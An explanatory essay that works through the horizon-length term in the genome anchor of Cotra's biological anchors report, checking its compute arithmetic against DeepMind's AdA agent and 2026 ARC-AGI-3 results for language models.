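# Horizon length and token count in the genome anchor's estimate of training compute

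## What training compute, data and horizon length mean

The biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), is a draft study of when it might become affordable to train "transformative AI" (TAI). Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI. She defines transformative AI as software that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview with the podcast host Filan (2021), she quantified this as a tenfold increase in the growth rate, so that the economy doubles in about two and a half years rather than 25. To make her forecast, she estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, then projects when somebody could pay for that much.

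Nobody could measure the first quantity, so Cotra compared six hypotheses that use the brain and its history as reference points. She counted computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain does while growing up, and its adjusted median is about 10^28 FLOP. The evolution anchor counts the computation done by all the nervous systems in our ancestry since the first neurons, which comes to about 10^41 FLOP. Three neural network hypotheses start from a model roughly as powerful as the brain and differ only in horizon length, and their medians run from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The genome anchor also assumes a model that takes about as much computation to run as the brain, but gives it only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes and sets the horizon length in years. According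 to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra put 65% of her weight on the three neural network hypotheses and 10% on the genome anchor, and her overall forecast had a median date of 2052.

Cotra described these estimates as "very much in flux" in the post that announced the report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI by blind trial and error on long tasks, and uses the report to put rough limits on the date. He adds that if long-horizon tasks turn out to matter, it is hard to see how there would be enough compute for the training runs by 2036. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, relays a finding that Cotra underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. That error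 changes the projected dates but does not affect the horizon length.

### Parameters, tokens and training

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training is the search for good values for them. The network produces an output, the training program scores it, and calculus gives the direction in which to move each parameter to improve the score slightly. The training program moves the parameters a small step in that direction and repeats the cycle. In Karnofsky's example of voice recognition, the model guesses what the speaker in an audio file said, is then given the right answer, and repeats this millions of times.

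Most of the computation goes into passing inputs through the network and calculating the corrections. In the simplest networks, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per pass, so doubling the network's size doubles the computation needed to run it. For common designs, Cotra gives a range of about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per pass.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model uses the preceding text to assign a probability to each token that might come next. The text contains the true next token, so each prediction can be scored immediately and without a human. The score, called the loss, is low when the model gave the true token a high probability. One page of text yields hundreds of predictions, each scored separately.

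Reinforcement learning is used when nobody has the right answer to each step. A model, usually called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game and occasionally receives a reward, a number that is higher when things have gone well. Training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Identifying those actions is hard because a single win or loss may come after thousands of them.

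Forecasters rely on scaling laws to extrapolate from small models to large ones. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) notes that in generative models, such as language models, loss usually falls smoothly as model size and training compute grow, following a power law plus a constant. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Cotra needed a law of this kind to estimate how much data a model of a given size requires.

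### The formula

For the neural network hypotheses and the genome anchor, Cotra estimated training compute as

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process what a human would process in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words. In Cotra's illustration, which Epoch AI quotes, a model runs on a thousand times as many FLOP per second as the brain but also processes 3,000 to 4,000 words a second. It therefore uses about as many FLOP per subjective second as the brain, so the speed of the hardware doesn't affect the comparison.

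P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants from a scaling law. K × P^α is the number of samples a model with P parameters needs, where a sample is one unit of training feedback. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each sample. Multiplying the number of samples by H gives the total experience in subjective seconds, and multiplying by F converts this to FLOP.

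It is hard to decide what counts as a sample. In the interview with Filan, Cotra called this the real crux behind the wide spread of the neural network hypotheses. A sample might be one word, with feedback on how well the model predicted it. It might be a ten-minute game of StarCraft with a win or a loss at the end, or an hour spent on a college maths problem before checking the answer in the back of the book. At the longest, it might be an animal's life, with reproduction as the only feedback.

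One of the report's worked examples sets K to 1,700 and α to 0.8, which means a model with ten billion parameters needs 170 billion samples. Cotra assumed that ordinary networks use roughly 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, so F is about 3 × 10^11 for this model. With the same model and number of samples, training takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP if each sample lasts one subjective second, about 2 × 10^26 if each lasts an hour, and nearly 2 × 10^30 if each lasts a year.

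The other constants are uncertain too. Hilton and colleagues cite a careful later measurement for language models, which found that the best model size grows roughly as the square root of the compute budget. Compute is roughly parameters times data, so this would put α near 1 rather than 0.8. A small change in the exponent makes a large difference for a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters, which is far larger than any model trained by 2020. It matters less for the genome anchor, whose parameter count was already within the range of existing models. Even so, Cotra named H as her biggest source of uncertainty and considered values from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

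### Effective horizon length

Cotra defines the effective horizon length as the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change to the model made its performance better or worse. For example, if two copies of a model have slightly different parameters, the effective horizon is how much experience each copy needs before an observer can say which performs better. The definition appears in an earlier part of the report and is quoted in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post by AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario.

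Several things make it longer:

- The consequences of an action take a long time to play out.
- True feedback is sparse, or the available stand-in for it is noisy or biased.
- Luck has a large part in the outcome.
- Some kinds of input are rare but very important to performance.

Next-token prediction is near the short extreme of horizon length, because the model gets feedback at every token. Running a company is near the long extreme, because a decision about whom to hire or which product to build may take years to show results, and those results also depend on many other decisions and on luck. AI Futures Project notes that an AI in a data centre can't practise such tasks a billion times a day.

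Cotra expected data requirements to grow in direct proportion to the effective horizon. For example, if a blank screen is inserted between every two normal frames of an Atari game, the model has to process twice as many frames to get the same information, so training should take twice as much compute.

The written definition of horizon length includes noise, but in her interview with Filan, Cotra treated the two separately. Her example of pure noise was an image classifier whose trainers flip a coin and reveal the right answer only half the time. The classifier needs more images, but it can process them in parallel because no guess depends on the one before. Making coffee is the opposite case, because the steps have to happen in order and the result is perfectly clear at the end. Both noise and a longer horizon increase the compute needed for training. Cotra separated them because she was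 willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as current ones, but expected their horizons to be longer, since more difficult and realistic tasks tend to have longer horizons.

"Effective" horizon length also accounts for the mix of skills with different horizons that most tasks require. Cotra imagines an agent that must learn to control a complicated body and also learn that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Learning about the reward has a horizon of 10,000 steps, but it is very simple and takes few examples. Learning to walk is far more complex and has a much shorter horizon. The average horizon, weighted by how much there is to learn at each length, could therefore be much closer to 1 step than to 10,000. Cotra was unsure how closely real training runs resemble this example, because it is hard to tell how much of a network's capacity goes to each skill.

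### Other quantities called a horizon

Four other quantities are easy to confuse with Cotra's multiplier, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over.

The credit-assignment horizon is a setting for the number of steps over which a reinforcement learning algorithm links an action to later rewards. Engineers usually control it with a discount rate, a number just below 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. At a rate of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third of its value. Cotra told Filan that discount rates implied a horizon of about seven seconds for Atari games in 2015, and about five to ten minutes for the strategy games Dota and StarCraft in 2020. (Her report gives only about two minutes for OpenAI's Dota system, in a game that lasts around twenty minutes.) Hilton and colleagues treat this setting as one ingredient of Cotra's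 multiplier, which also includes factors such as sparse rewards and noise. They speculate that the discount rate gives only an upper limit on a task's horizon in the wider sense.

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, uses "time horizon" for the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%. The length is the time a skilled human needs, so a model with a one-hour time horizon might finish in minutes. METR (2026) explains that the estimates come from a logistic curve, an S-shaped line fitted to successes and failures at tasks of different lengths. The curve has only two parameters, so the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% one. METR's time horizon measures a finished model, whereas Cotra's multiplier describes the problem on which developers train it. AI Futures Project connect the two by arguing that models struggle with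 long tasks because their training consists mostly of short ones, though they acknowledge that Cotra's definition differs from theirs. This causal claim is plausible, but a model that learned from very short samples and then did well on month-long tasks would still have a long time horizon in METR's sense.

Context length is the number of tokens a language model can take into account at once. For GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, it was 2,048, less than ten minutes of reading. A longer context lets the model use information from further back in the text, but in next-token prediction the feedback still comes after each token.

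*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses "effective horizon" in another sense, roughly the number of steps of lookahead search needed to find the best next action.

### More samples or longer samples

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, which Cotra converts to about 3,000 subjective years of reading. That text provides 300 billion samples if each sample is one token, but only about 3,000 if each is one subjective year long. Even 3,000 is too high, because GPT-3 received no feedback on how any of those years turned out.

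Developers have since trained much smaller models on far more text, well past the amount that makes the best use of a fixed compute budget. Training on more tokens increases the number of samples, while a longer horizon increases the compute needed for each sample. A small model's progress on trillions of one-token samples is evidence about K × P^α, the number of samples a model can use. It is evidence about the horizon length, H, only if skills learned from immediate feedback transfer to tasks where the feedback takes months or years, and Cotra's formula doesn't specify how much transfer to expect.

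## The genome anchor's estimate worked through

Cotra's median for the genome anchor is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The horizon length, which she based on how long animals take to reproduce, accounts for slightly more than eight of the orders of magnitude in that figure. The rest come from the computation needed to run the model and the number of samples.

### Inputs and multiplication

The genome anchor assumes one parameter per byte of the human genome. Each base pair takes one of four values, so a byte holds four of them, and the genome's roughly three billion base pairs fit into 750 megabytes. The parameter count, P, is therefore 7.5 × 10^8. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that code for large brains, rather than directly through all possible large brains, and Cotra thought human researchers might be able to compete with that search. She allowed for a parameter count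 about a thousand times larger or smaller, but she didn't estimate how much of the genome is related to the brain.

F is 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the human brain. The factor of ten is an allowance for how sophisticated network designs were in 2020.

She used a log-uniform distribution for the horizon, from about 3 × 10^7 to 10^9 subjective seconds, or 1 to 32 years. Every doubling within that range is equally likely, so a horizon of 2 to 4 years is as likely as one of 8 to 16. The median is the geometric mean of the two ends, about 1.7 × 10^8 seconds, or five and a half years.

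F × H comes to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a single sample. Cotra puts the computation of a human brain from birth to age 32 at about 10^24 FLOP, so each sample costs a little more than a human life up to that age. The total then depends on the number of samples, and her report supports three different figures:

- One sample per parameter means 750 million samples and about 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP.
- The stated median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP implies about 1.7 billion samples, or a little over two per parameter.
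- The formula with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the values in her worked examples, gives about 2 × 10^10 samples, nearly 30 per parameter, and about 4 × 10^34 FLOP.

Cotra doesn't show the multiplication behind her median, so it isn't certain why the median is about twelve times lower than the formula's result. The most likely reason is that her forecast uses probability distributions for K and α rather than single values. With K at 1,700, an α of 0.68 would reproduce the stated median. The fixed values also give results higher than her medians for the short-, medium- and long-horizon neural networks, by factors of about 20, 7 and 2, so the gap doesn't seem to come from anything specific to the genome.

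The published medians are approximate. Epoch AI gives about 10^33 for the genome anchor, and its figures for the short- and long-horizon networks each differ from Cotra's by a factor of ten, in opposite directions. These differences are small compared with the effect of the horizon length.

### Changing one input at a time

The table starts from the stated median and changes one input in each row.

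| Change | Training FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^33 |
| Horizon of 32 years | 2 × 10^34 |
| Horizon of 1 year | 5 × 10^32 |
| Horizon of 3 months | 1 × 10^32 |
| Horizon of 1 hour | 6 × 10^28 |
| Horizon of 1 second | 2 × 10^25 |
| Ten times as many samples | 3 × 10^34 |
| A tenth as many samples | 3 × 10^32 |
| Running compute of 10^15, as in the brain | 3 × 10^32 |
| 3 × 10^14 parameters, as in the neural network hypotheses | 9 × 10^37 |

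The last row assumes that the number of samples grows as P^0.8. Under the same assumption, if only a tenth of the genome mattered for the brain, the total would fall to about 5 × 10^32.

An exponent near 1 instead of 0.8 matters mainly for much larger models. Jacob Hilton, commenting on a 2022 post by nostalgebraist, *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, noted that a model 100,000 times larger than models at the time would need ten times the compute Cotra estimated.

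The horizon matters far more. Cutting it to one second removes almost all the distance between the genome anchor and training runs that companies could already afford. Epoch AI estimates that training PaLM, a Google language model, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a seventh of the one-second figure. Cotra argued that if totals that low were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already, or at least one with a massive economic effect. She gave no probability to totals below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of totals up to 10^27. A genome anchor with a one-second horizon would therefore fall in a range that she already thought unlikely.

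She also did not offer short- and medium-horizon versions of this anchor, as she did for the neural networks. Epoch AI explains that the anchor assumes a training process structured like evolution, in which feedback on a genome's fitness is sparse, so only long horizons make sense. With horizons this long, training at the stated median takes about nine billion subjective years of experience, compared with the 400,000 that DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar needed.

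### Why the horizon is years long

Cotra thinks that for a transformative model to raise the growth rate tenfold on its own, it would have to take over a wide range of jobs or speed up research on other transformative technologies by much more than tenfold. Either way it would keep running into subjects that its training data didn't fully cover. It would have to learn these about as efficiently as a person does, and human researchers would be too slow to help it much.

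This is reasonable for a model that has to replace human workers entirely. It is weaker for transformative AI in general, and the same report contains much of the contrary evidence. Cotra thought that short-horizon models could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people did in 2020. Her examples include customer service, scheduling, routine coding and repetitive factory work. She also noted that parts of law, medicine and venture capital consist of separate episodes, lasting hours or days, in which someone studies a new case and then gives advice or makes a decision. Five percent is far short of a tenfold rise in growth, but she allowed that people might make up for the models' weaknesses and still get an effect large enough to count as transformative. In that case, no single model would need to learn as efficiently as a human.

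Cotra next considered how a model could come to learn efficiently. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), makes the repeated small parameter adjustments described earlier and requires enormous amounts of experience. Professional StarCraft and Dota players train for a few years, while OpenAI's Dota system needed 7,000 subjective years and AlphaStar needed far more. SGD's efficiency had not improved dramatically in decades, so Cotra doubted that researchers would write an algorithm by hand that learns as efficiently as people. Her alternative was meta-learning, in which developers use SGD to find a model that then learns new skills by a faster procedure of its own.

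GPT-3 was already a partial counterexample in 2020 to the idea that meta-learning requires long samples. It was trained to predict one token at a time, yet it could pick up a task from a few examples in its input. Cotra replies that these were mostly tasks that a person would understand from the description alone and finish in under a minute, which is consistent with a short horizon. She thought meta-learning had achieved little by then because of some combination of models being too small and horizons being too short. The evidence at the time wasn't enough to separate these explanations. If model size was the main obstacle, the poor results didn't support a horizon of years.

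The last part of the argument estimates the horizon length. Cotra thinks natural selection made animals good at learning over hundreds of millions of generations. Dogs, for example, can learn over a period of months to guide blind people or herd sheep, skills they were not directly selected for. Generations probably lasted several months or years on average during the relevant part of evolution. She infers that it could take about that much experience to tell which of two similar models is better at learning new skills. She calls this a "naive" default and thinks the true figure could be much lower.

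She also sketches two forms such training might take. In one, several copies of a model would compete and cooperate in rich simulated environments, in episodes that last years of subjective time. In the other, a model would spend a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel, and a person would judge only the result. At human speed a single sample would take five and a half years, so developers would have to run the model much faster. Even at a thousand times human speed, a sample would take two days, and people could take part in only a tiny share of the training. Simulating the environment also takes computation, but Cotra's formula has no term for this, as a passage quoted in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* makes clear. The total is therefore too low if a realistic environment takes a lot of computation to simulate.

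### Whether a generation is the right unit

Even if the argument is right, it doesn't quite support the genome anchor's range of one to 32 years, because generations of "several months or years" would put part of the distribution below one year. With a typical generation of three months, the estimate falls by a factor of about 20.

A more basic problem is that the length of a generation isn't the time needed to find out which animal learns better. Selection acts through reproduction, which also depends on disease, weather, predators and much else. A researcher can test directly which of two models learns faster. Cotra makes a similar point about the evolution anchor, saying that fitness was often a very noisy signal and that artificial environments could provide much cleaner tests.

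The noise could also make the effective horizon longer than a generation. One animal's life gives almost no evidence about whether a small genetic change helps, so selection had to average over many lives to favour it. Her definition, taken literally, would put evolution's effective horizon at many generations. Using exactly one generation makes sense only if the noise is accounted for in the number of samples instead, and then it isn't clear that a scaling law from less noisy problems gives the right number of samples.

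Cotra lists several ways in which developers might shorten the horizon. They could train a model to imitate experts, or have people reward behaviour they expect to turn out well, much as parents approve of homework whose benefits come years later. They could also train a model on short reasoning steps and chain these together into long decisions. In some tasks the model acts only at the beginning, so developers don't have to run it while the consequences play out. Some skills may also generalise from short tasks to long ones. She mentions that people can plan for periods much longer than one generation, although selection worked on the outcomes of single generations.

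Because she took these possibilities seriously, she gave her highest weight, 30%, to the medium-horizon neural network. If the naive starting point is a horizon of months or years, she found it highly plausible that such methods would shorten it by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The same reduction would lower the genome anchor's median from 3 × 10^33 FLOP to between 3 × 10^30 and 3 × 10^31 FLOP. The stated median assumes that none of these methods work, so the multiplier of 10^8 is a cautious starting point in her own analysis, well above what she considered most likely for a transformative model.

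### Evolution as the outer of two learning processes

The argument also depends on treating evolution as the counterpart of training a network. Animals also learn throughout their lives, with constant feedback. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain making two updates per second would make about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. In that time, selection makes one slight change to the balance of genes in the population. If lifetime learning is the better counterpart of SGD, a generation is the length of a whole training run.

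*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* proposes, roughly, that the genome corresponds to the code engineers write to train and run an agent, lifetime learning to the training, and the adult's way of thinking to the trained agent. Engineers take the place of evolution. In this analogy, the genome's 750 megabytes limits the length of the program but isn't evidence of how many parameters SGD has to set.

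The reviewer David Roodman keeps a role for both processes in *Comments on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2021). His summary, reproduced in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, proposes a single framework with two levels of training. At the lower level, a network learns its parameters, as an animal learns while it grows up. At the upper level, AI researchers explore possible designs and choose the hyperparameters, such as the layout of the network or the size of each update. Evolution did the corresponding work in biology. Each step at the upper level is a complete training run, which consists of a huge number of small updates.

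Cotra's numbers fit this framework surprisingly well. At the stated median, the genome anchor amounts to about 1.7 billion training runs of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP each, and each run is roughly one human life. AI companies, however, choose designs by experimenting with small models and extrapolating, then train the largest model once or a few times. If a hundred full runs were enough, the total would be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Each run would still last years, but there would be about 17 million times fewer of them.

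A critic can accept that selection acted once per generation and still reject the estimate by arguing that researchers can find a good design in far fewer trials than evolution needed. Cotra was sceptical of the most optimistic version of this argument, the lifetime anchor, and gave it a weight of 5%, partly because it implied a substantial chance that companies could already have trained a transformative model.

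Roodman's main complaint was that she combined the anchors by taking a weighted average of their probability distributions. He thinks of the anchors as uncertain measurements of one quantity, and the Bayesian way to combine such measurements is to multiply their distributions. This favours values that are at least somewhat plausible under every anchor. Readers of *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative model will look like. A short-horizon network and a long-horizon network can't both be the correct description, so requiring them to agree gains nothing. The readers seem right, but their reply doesn't affect his two-level framework, which is the part that bears on the horizon.

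### A compact architecture or a number of long samples

Cotra describes two ways to interpret the genome anchor. It could mean that researchers could design a transformative model with only about 750 million parameters if they tried for two to five years. Or the model could be an ordinary large network, and the genome could indicate how many of its training samples must be long.

She was quite sceptical about a compact architecture. With 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, each parameter would take part in about 13 million operations per subjective second, compared with at most about 100 per pass in ordinary networks. Programs can do far more computation per parameter than ordinary networks do. The chess computer Deep Blue, for instance, did an enormous amount of search with few learned values, but its programmers supplied most of the structure. To build a compact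 transformative model, researchers would similarly have to know a great deal about how to build a mind, or understand how the genome directs the growth of a brain.

Her other objections concern training. If it were easy to get good results from so few parameters, researchers would probably have done it already, because they would have needed less data and a lot less computation. Nobody knew whether SGD could search such a space of models. It might need many more samples per parameter than it does for ordinary networks, or there might be no usable gradient.

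She found the other interpretation more convincing, though she remained somewhat sceptical. On that interpretation, the network has around 3 × 10^14 parameters, and the formula with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 gives it about 6.5 × 10^14 samples. Suppose 750 million of these last five and a half years each and the rest last one second. Only about one sample in 900,000 is long, but the long samples take up more than 99% of the training compute, so the total of about 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP is the same as for a compact model with one sample per parameter.

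The reasoning behind the number is that whatever evolution learned over generations fitted into 750 megabytes, so there may be relatively little to learn at that timescale. This is a plausible upper limit on the information, but it doesn't convert reliably into a number of samples, because a single sample could provide much more than a byte, or much less if its outcome is mostly luck. Cotra didn't think the genome was a clearly better guide than other ways of estimating the share of long samples. She also thought that, on either interpretation, researchers should already have seen better results from meta-learning, including on her test case of unfamiliar video games.

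She still gave the anchor a 10% weight, mostly because it was useful as a guide to the number of long samples. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* gives it 1% in each of three alternative sets of weights, all of which put more weight on the short-horizon network and the lifetime anchor than she did.

The choice of interpretation affects what we can conclude from a small language model. Suppose an ordinary model with 750 million parameters is trained on a trillion tokens. It has about 600 times as many samples as the genome anchor's median implies, but only about 10,000 subjective years of experience, roughly a million times less than the median implies. At 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, it also uses over 400,000 times less computation per subjective second than Cotra assumed.

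This model matches the compact architecture in its number of parameters but in little else. If it fails at long tasks, the cause could be the missing computation, the design or the short samples, so the failure is weak evidence for a long horizon. Learning new skills over months as well as people do would be much more informative, because it would show that this ability, at least, requires neither brain-scale computation nor feedback delayed by years.

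If the genome only indicates the number of long samples, the match in parameter count is a coincidence. The 750 million then refers to years-long samples for a network several hundred thousand times larger than the small model, which has been trained on none of them. The direct test would be to train a large network mostly on short samples and see how many long ones it needs before it can learn over months. If a small model performed well on long tasks after training only on short samples, that would be indirect evidence that those tasks require few long samples or none, and a larger network would probably not need more.

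## Learning an unfamiliar video game, the report's own test

Nobody could run the genome anchor's training in 2020, but Cotra also applied her formula to a more feasible task, training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She estimated the training compute for an ordinary network and for one with as many parameters as a genome has bytes. The genome-sized network needed so little that she took the lack of such a model in 2020 as evidence against the genome anchor.

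### The two estimates

A typical person needs several hours to get good at a new game, and Cotra set the horizon at one subjective hour. She based the model's size on animal brains. Mice can learn fairly complex behaviours, and a mouse brain has about 10^12 synapses, which she converted to about 10^12 FLOP per second. She guessed that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and chose 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and three billion parameters.

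With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, three billion parameters require about 6.5 × 10^10 samples, so the total is

3,600 × 10^11 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At Cotra's price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP would cost 200 million dollars. The formula printed in the report has 10^11 where the parameter count should be, which would give about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or four billion dollars. The stated result follows only from three billion parameters, so the mistake seems to be in the printed formula and not in the calculation. Cotra was not surprised that nobody had spent 200 million dollars on a skill with so little commercial value.

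For the cheap version, Cotra noted that mice have about as many base pairs as people, so a mouse also needs 750 million parameters. She kept the one-hour horizon and the 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and assumed one sample per parameter. This gives 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost $2.7 million. (The report gives $2.25 million, which matches an hour of 3,000 seconds instead of 3,600.) Researchers could easily afford a few million dollars and had tried meta-learning in various ways, but no model could learn a complex new skill, such as a game, over several subjective minutes. Cotra called this substantial evidence against the anchor.

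It is weaker evidence than it looks. The genome-sized network has a quarter of the ordinary network's parameters, which makes it only about three times cheaper to train under the formula. The remaining saving, a factor of nearly 30, comes from switching to one sample per parameter. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 for both networks, the genome version would have cost about 77 million dollars, and its absence would have been nearly as unsurprising as the absence of the 200-million-dollar version. The genome anchor uses her usual scaling law, so the higher price is at least as faithful to the anchor as the lower one.

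The test also does not cover the compact architecture's most unusual feature, its millions of operations per parameter in each subjective second. The game-learning version does only 133, well within the range Cotra gives for ordinary networks. Success or failure at this scale would therefore be weak evidence about whether compact architectures can work.

### DeepMind's adaptive agent

Two and a half years after the draft report, Bauer, Baumli, Behbahani and colleagues at DeepMind came close to producing the missing result. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), they trained an agent called AdA in XLand, a program that generates small three-dimensional worlds with more than 10^40 possible tasks. Each task has a goal, such as holding a black cube, and most have rules about what happens when objects meet. DeepMind often hid some or all of these rules.

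A trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory. Each training episode consisted of one to six trials of the same task. The agent's parameters stay fixed during a test, so it can improve from one trial to the next only by using what it remembers. In one test task, the agent has to hold a black cube in a world that starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube when the right objects come together, and another destroys the ingredients. Bauer and colleagues saw the agent try different combinations in the first trial or two, then collect the right objects more directly once it had found the combination that worked.

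The study compared AdA with 100 people on 30 handmade tasks that were not in AdA's training set. The people first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and general mechanics. Both improved with more trials, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the people's on most tasks. The absolute scores are harder to compare because the human players reported lag. People, but not AdA, could solve a task that required using one object to push another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA did better on some tasks that probably required very precise control.

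The main version of AdA had 353 million parameters, less than half the genome's figure, and trained for 100 billion steps, or a little over 400 years of play at 7.5 steps per second. Bauer and colleagues report that each step took about 1.8 × 10^10 FLOP to choose an action and 3.2 × 10^9 FLOP to learn from it. They suspect that the figure for choosing an action is high because the hardware handled single steps inefficiently. If it is accurate, running AdA took 1.3 × 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, very near Cotra's guess, and training took about 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

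If trial lengths and the number of trials were evenly spread, an average episode lasted about 90 seconds. The table treats each episode as one sample.

| Training run | Parameters | Sample length | Samples | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, Cotra's estimate | 3 × 10^9 | 1 hour | 6.5 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Genome-sized network, Cotra's estimate | 7.5 × 10^8 | 1 hour | 7.5 × 10^8 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
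| AdA, from the formula | 3.5 × 10^8 | 90 seconds | 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| AdA, as trained | 3.5 × 10^8 | 90 seconds | 1.5 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^21 |

Under the formula, AdA would have needed nearly 80 times as many episodes as it had. If the formula's constants are about right, the effective horizon must have been much shorter than an episode, because 400 years of play divided into 1.2 × 10^10 samples is about one second per sample. With one sample per parameter, the horizon is 38 seconds, roughly one long trial. Both horizons are believable, since AdA received a reward in every frame in which it met the goal and didn't have to wait until the end of an episode for feedback. It also spent its first four billion steps learning partly from a smaller agent DeepMind had already trained. The calculation is rough, since AdA was still improving when training stopped and Cotra's constants weren't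 fitted to this kind of problem.

Bauer and colleagues also varied the length of the episodes. Agents trained on up to six trials per episode stopped improving after about 13. The researchers then trained a 76-million-parameter agent on up to 24 trials and extended its memory, and it could keep adapting over episodes of more than 30 minutes. They used 50 billion training steps for both short and long episodes, so the agent with longer ones saw only about a quarter as many, yet it did better in later trials. This is some evidence against the assumption that data requirements grow in proportion to the horizon. The evidence is limited because the researchers didn't measure how many steps each agent needed to reach the same score, and a longer episode was just more attempts at the same short task.

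AdA doesn't quite pass the test for which Cotra estimated training compute. All XLand tasks share the same controls, camera and physics, and the agent had 400 years to learn these. It therefore only had to learn new rules within a familiar game, while a person who picks up an unfamiliar game has to work out much more. But AdA did learn fairly complex things over several minutes, an ability Cotra had found missing, using far less computation than even her low estimate. The result also came within the two to five years of effort that her definition allows. The lack of such an agent in 2020 should therefore count only weakly against the genome anchor.

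AdA doesn't do much to support the anchor's total either. Its episodes were about two million times shorter than the anchor's median horizon, and its network was ordinary. It is good evidence that a model with fewer parameters than the genome has bytes can learn to learn over minutes, but it doesn't establish whether the same approach would work over months.

Some of the earlier failures in meta-learning probably had more to do with engineering than with small models or short horizons, the two causes Cotra gives. Bauer and colleagues found that a simple recurrent network, which carries its memory forward in a fixed-size state, couldn't adapt in XLand at all. Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty worked much better than choosing them at random. A large network trained from scratch did worse than a much smaller one, and overtook it only when it first learned from a trained teacher.

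### Language models on unfamiliar games

By 2026, researchers were testing large language models on games that came without instructions. The best-known test is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence. Its 135 games take place on a grid of coloured cells. The player has a few possible actions and must discover the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Most games take people a few minutes.

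The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. Because the formula squares the ratio, a model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% for that level. Thinking doesn't count as an action. In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

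Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 at 99.95% at the start of September. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 100%.

These are better than typical human results. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so it excludes anyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. On other games of this kind, people in *Reason to Play* (2026) solved 75% of the levels they were given.

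Learning from few actions can still be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost nearly 19,000 dollars, or about 340 dollars for each of the 55 games in that set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about 13 dollars per game before bonuses. Cotra asked about speed in subjective time, so the cost of running the model doesn't disqualify the result. But a large model that thinks at length between moves may use far more than 10^11 FLOP per subjective second.

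Part of the improvement came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages what it remembers. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that kept only the notes the model chose to write, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI found that a similar change raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. In *Twin* (2026), one frontier model scored 7.8% when it played directly, 61.1% with an ordinary coding harness, and 93.3% when it also wrote and tested a program that simulated the game.

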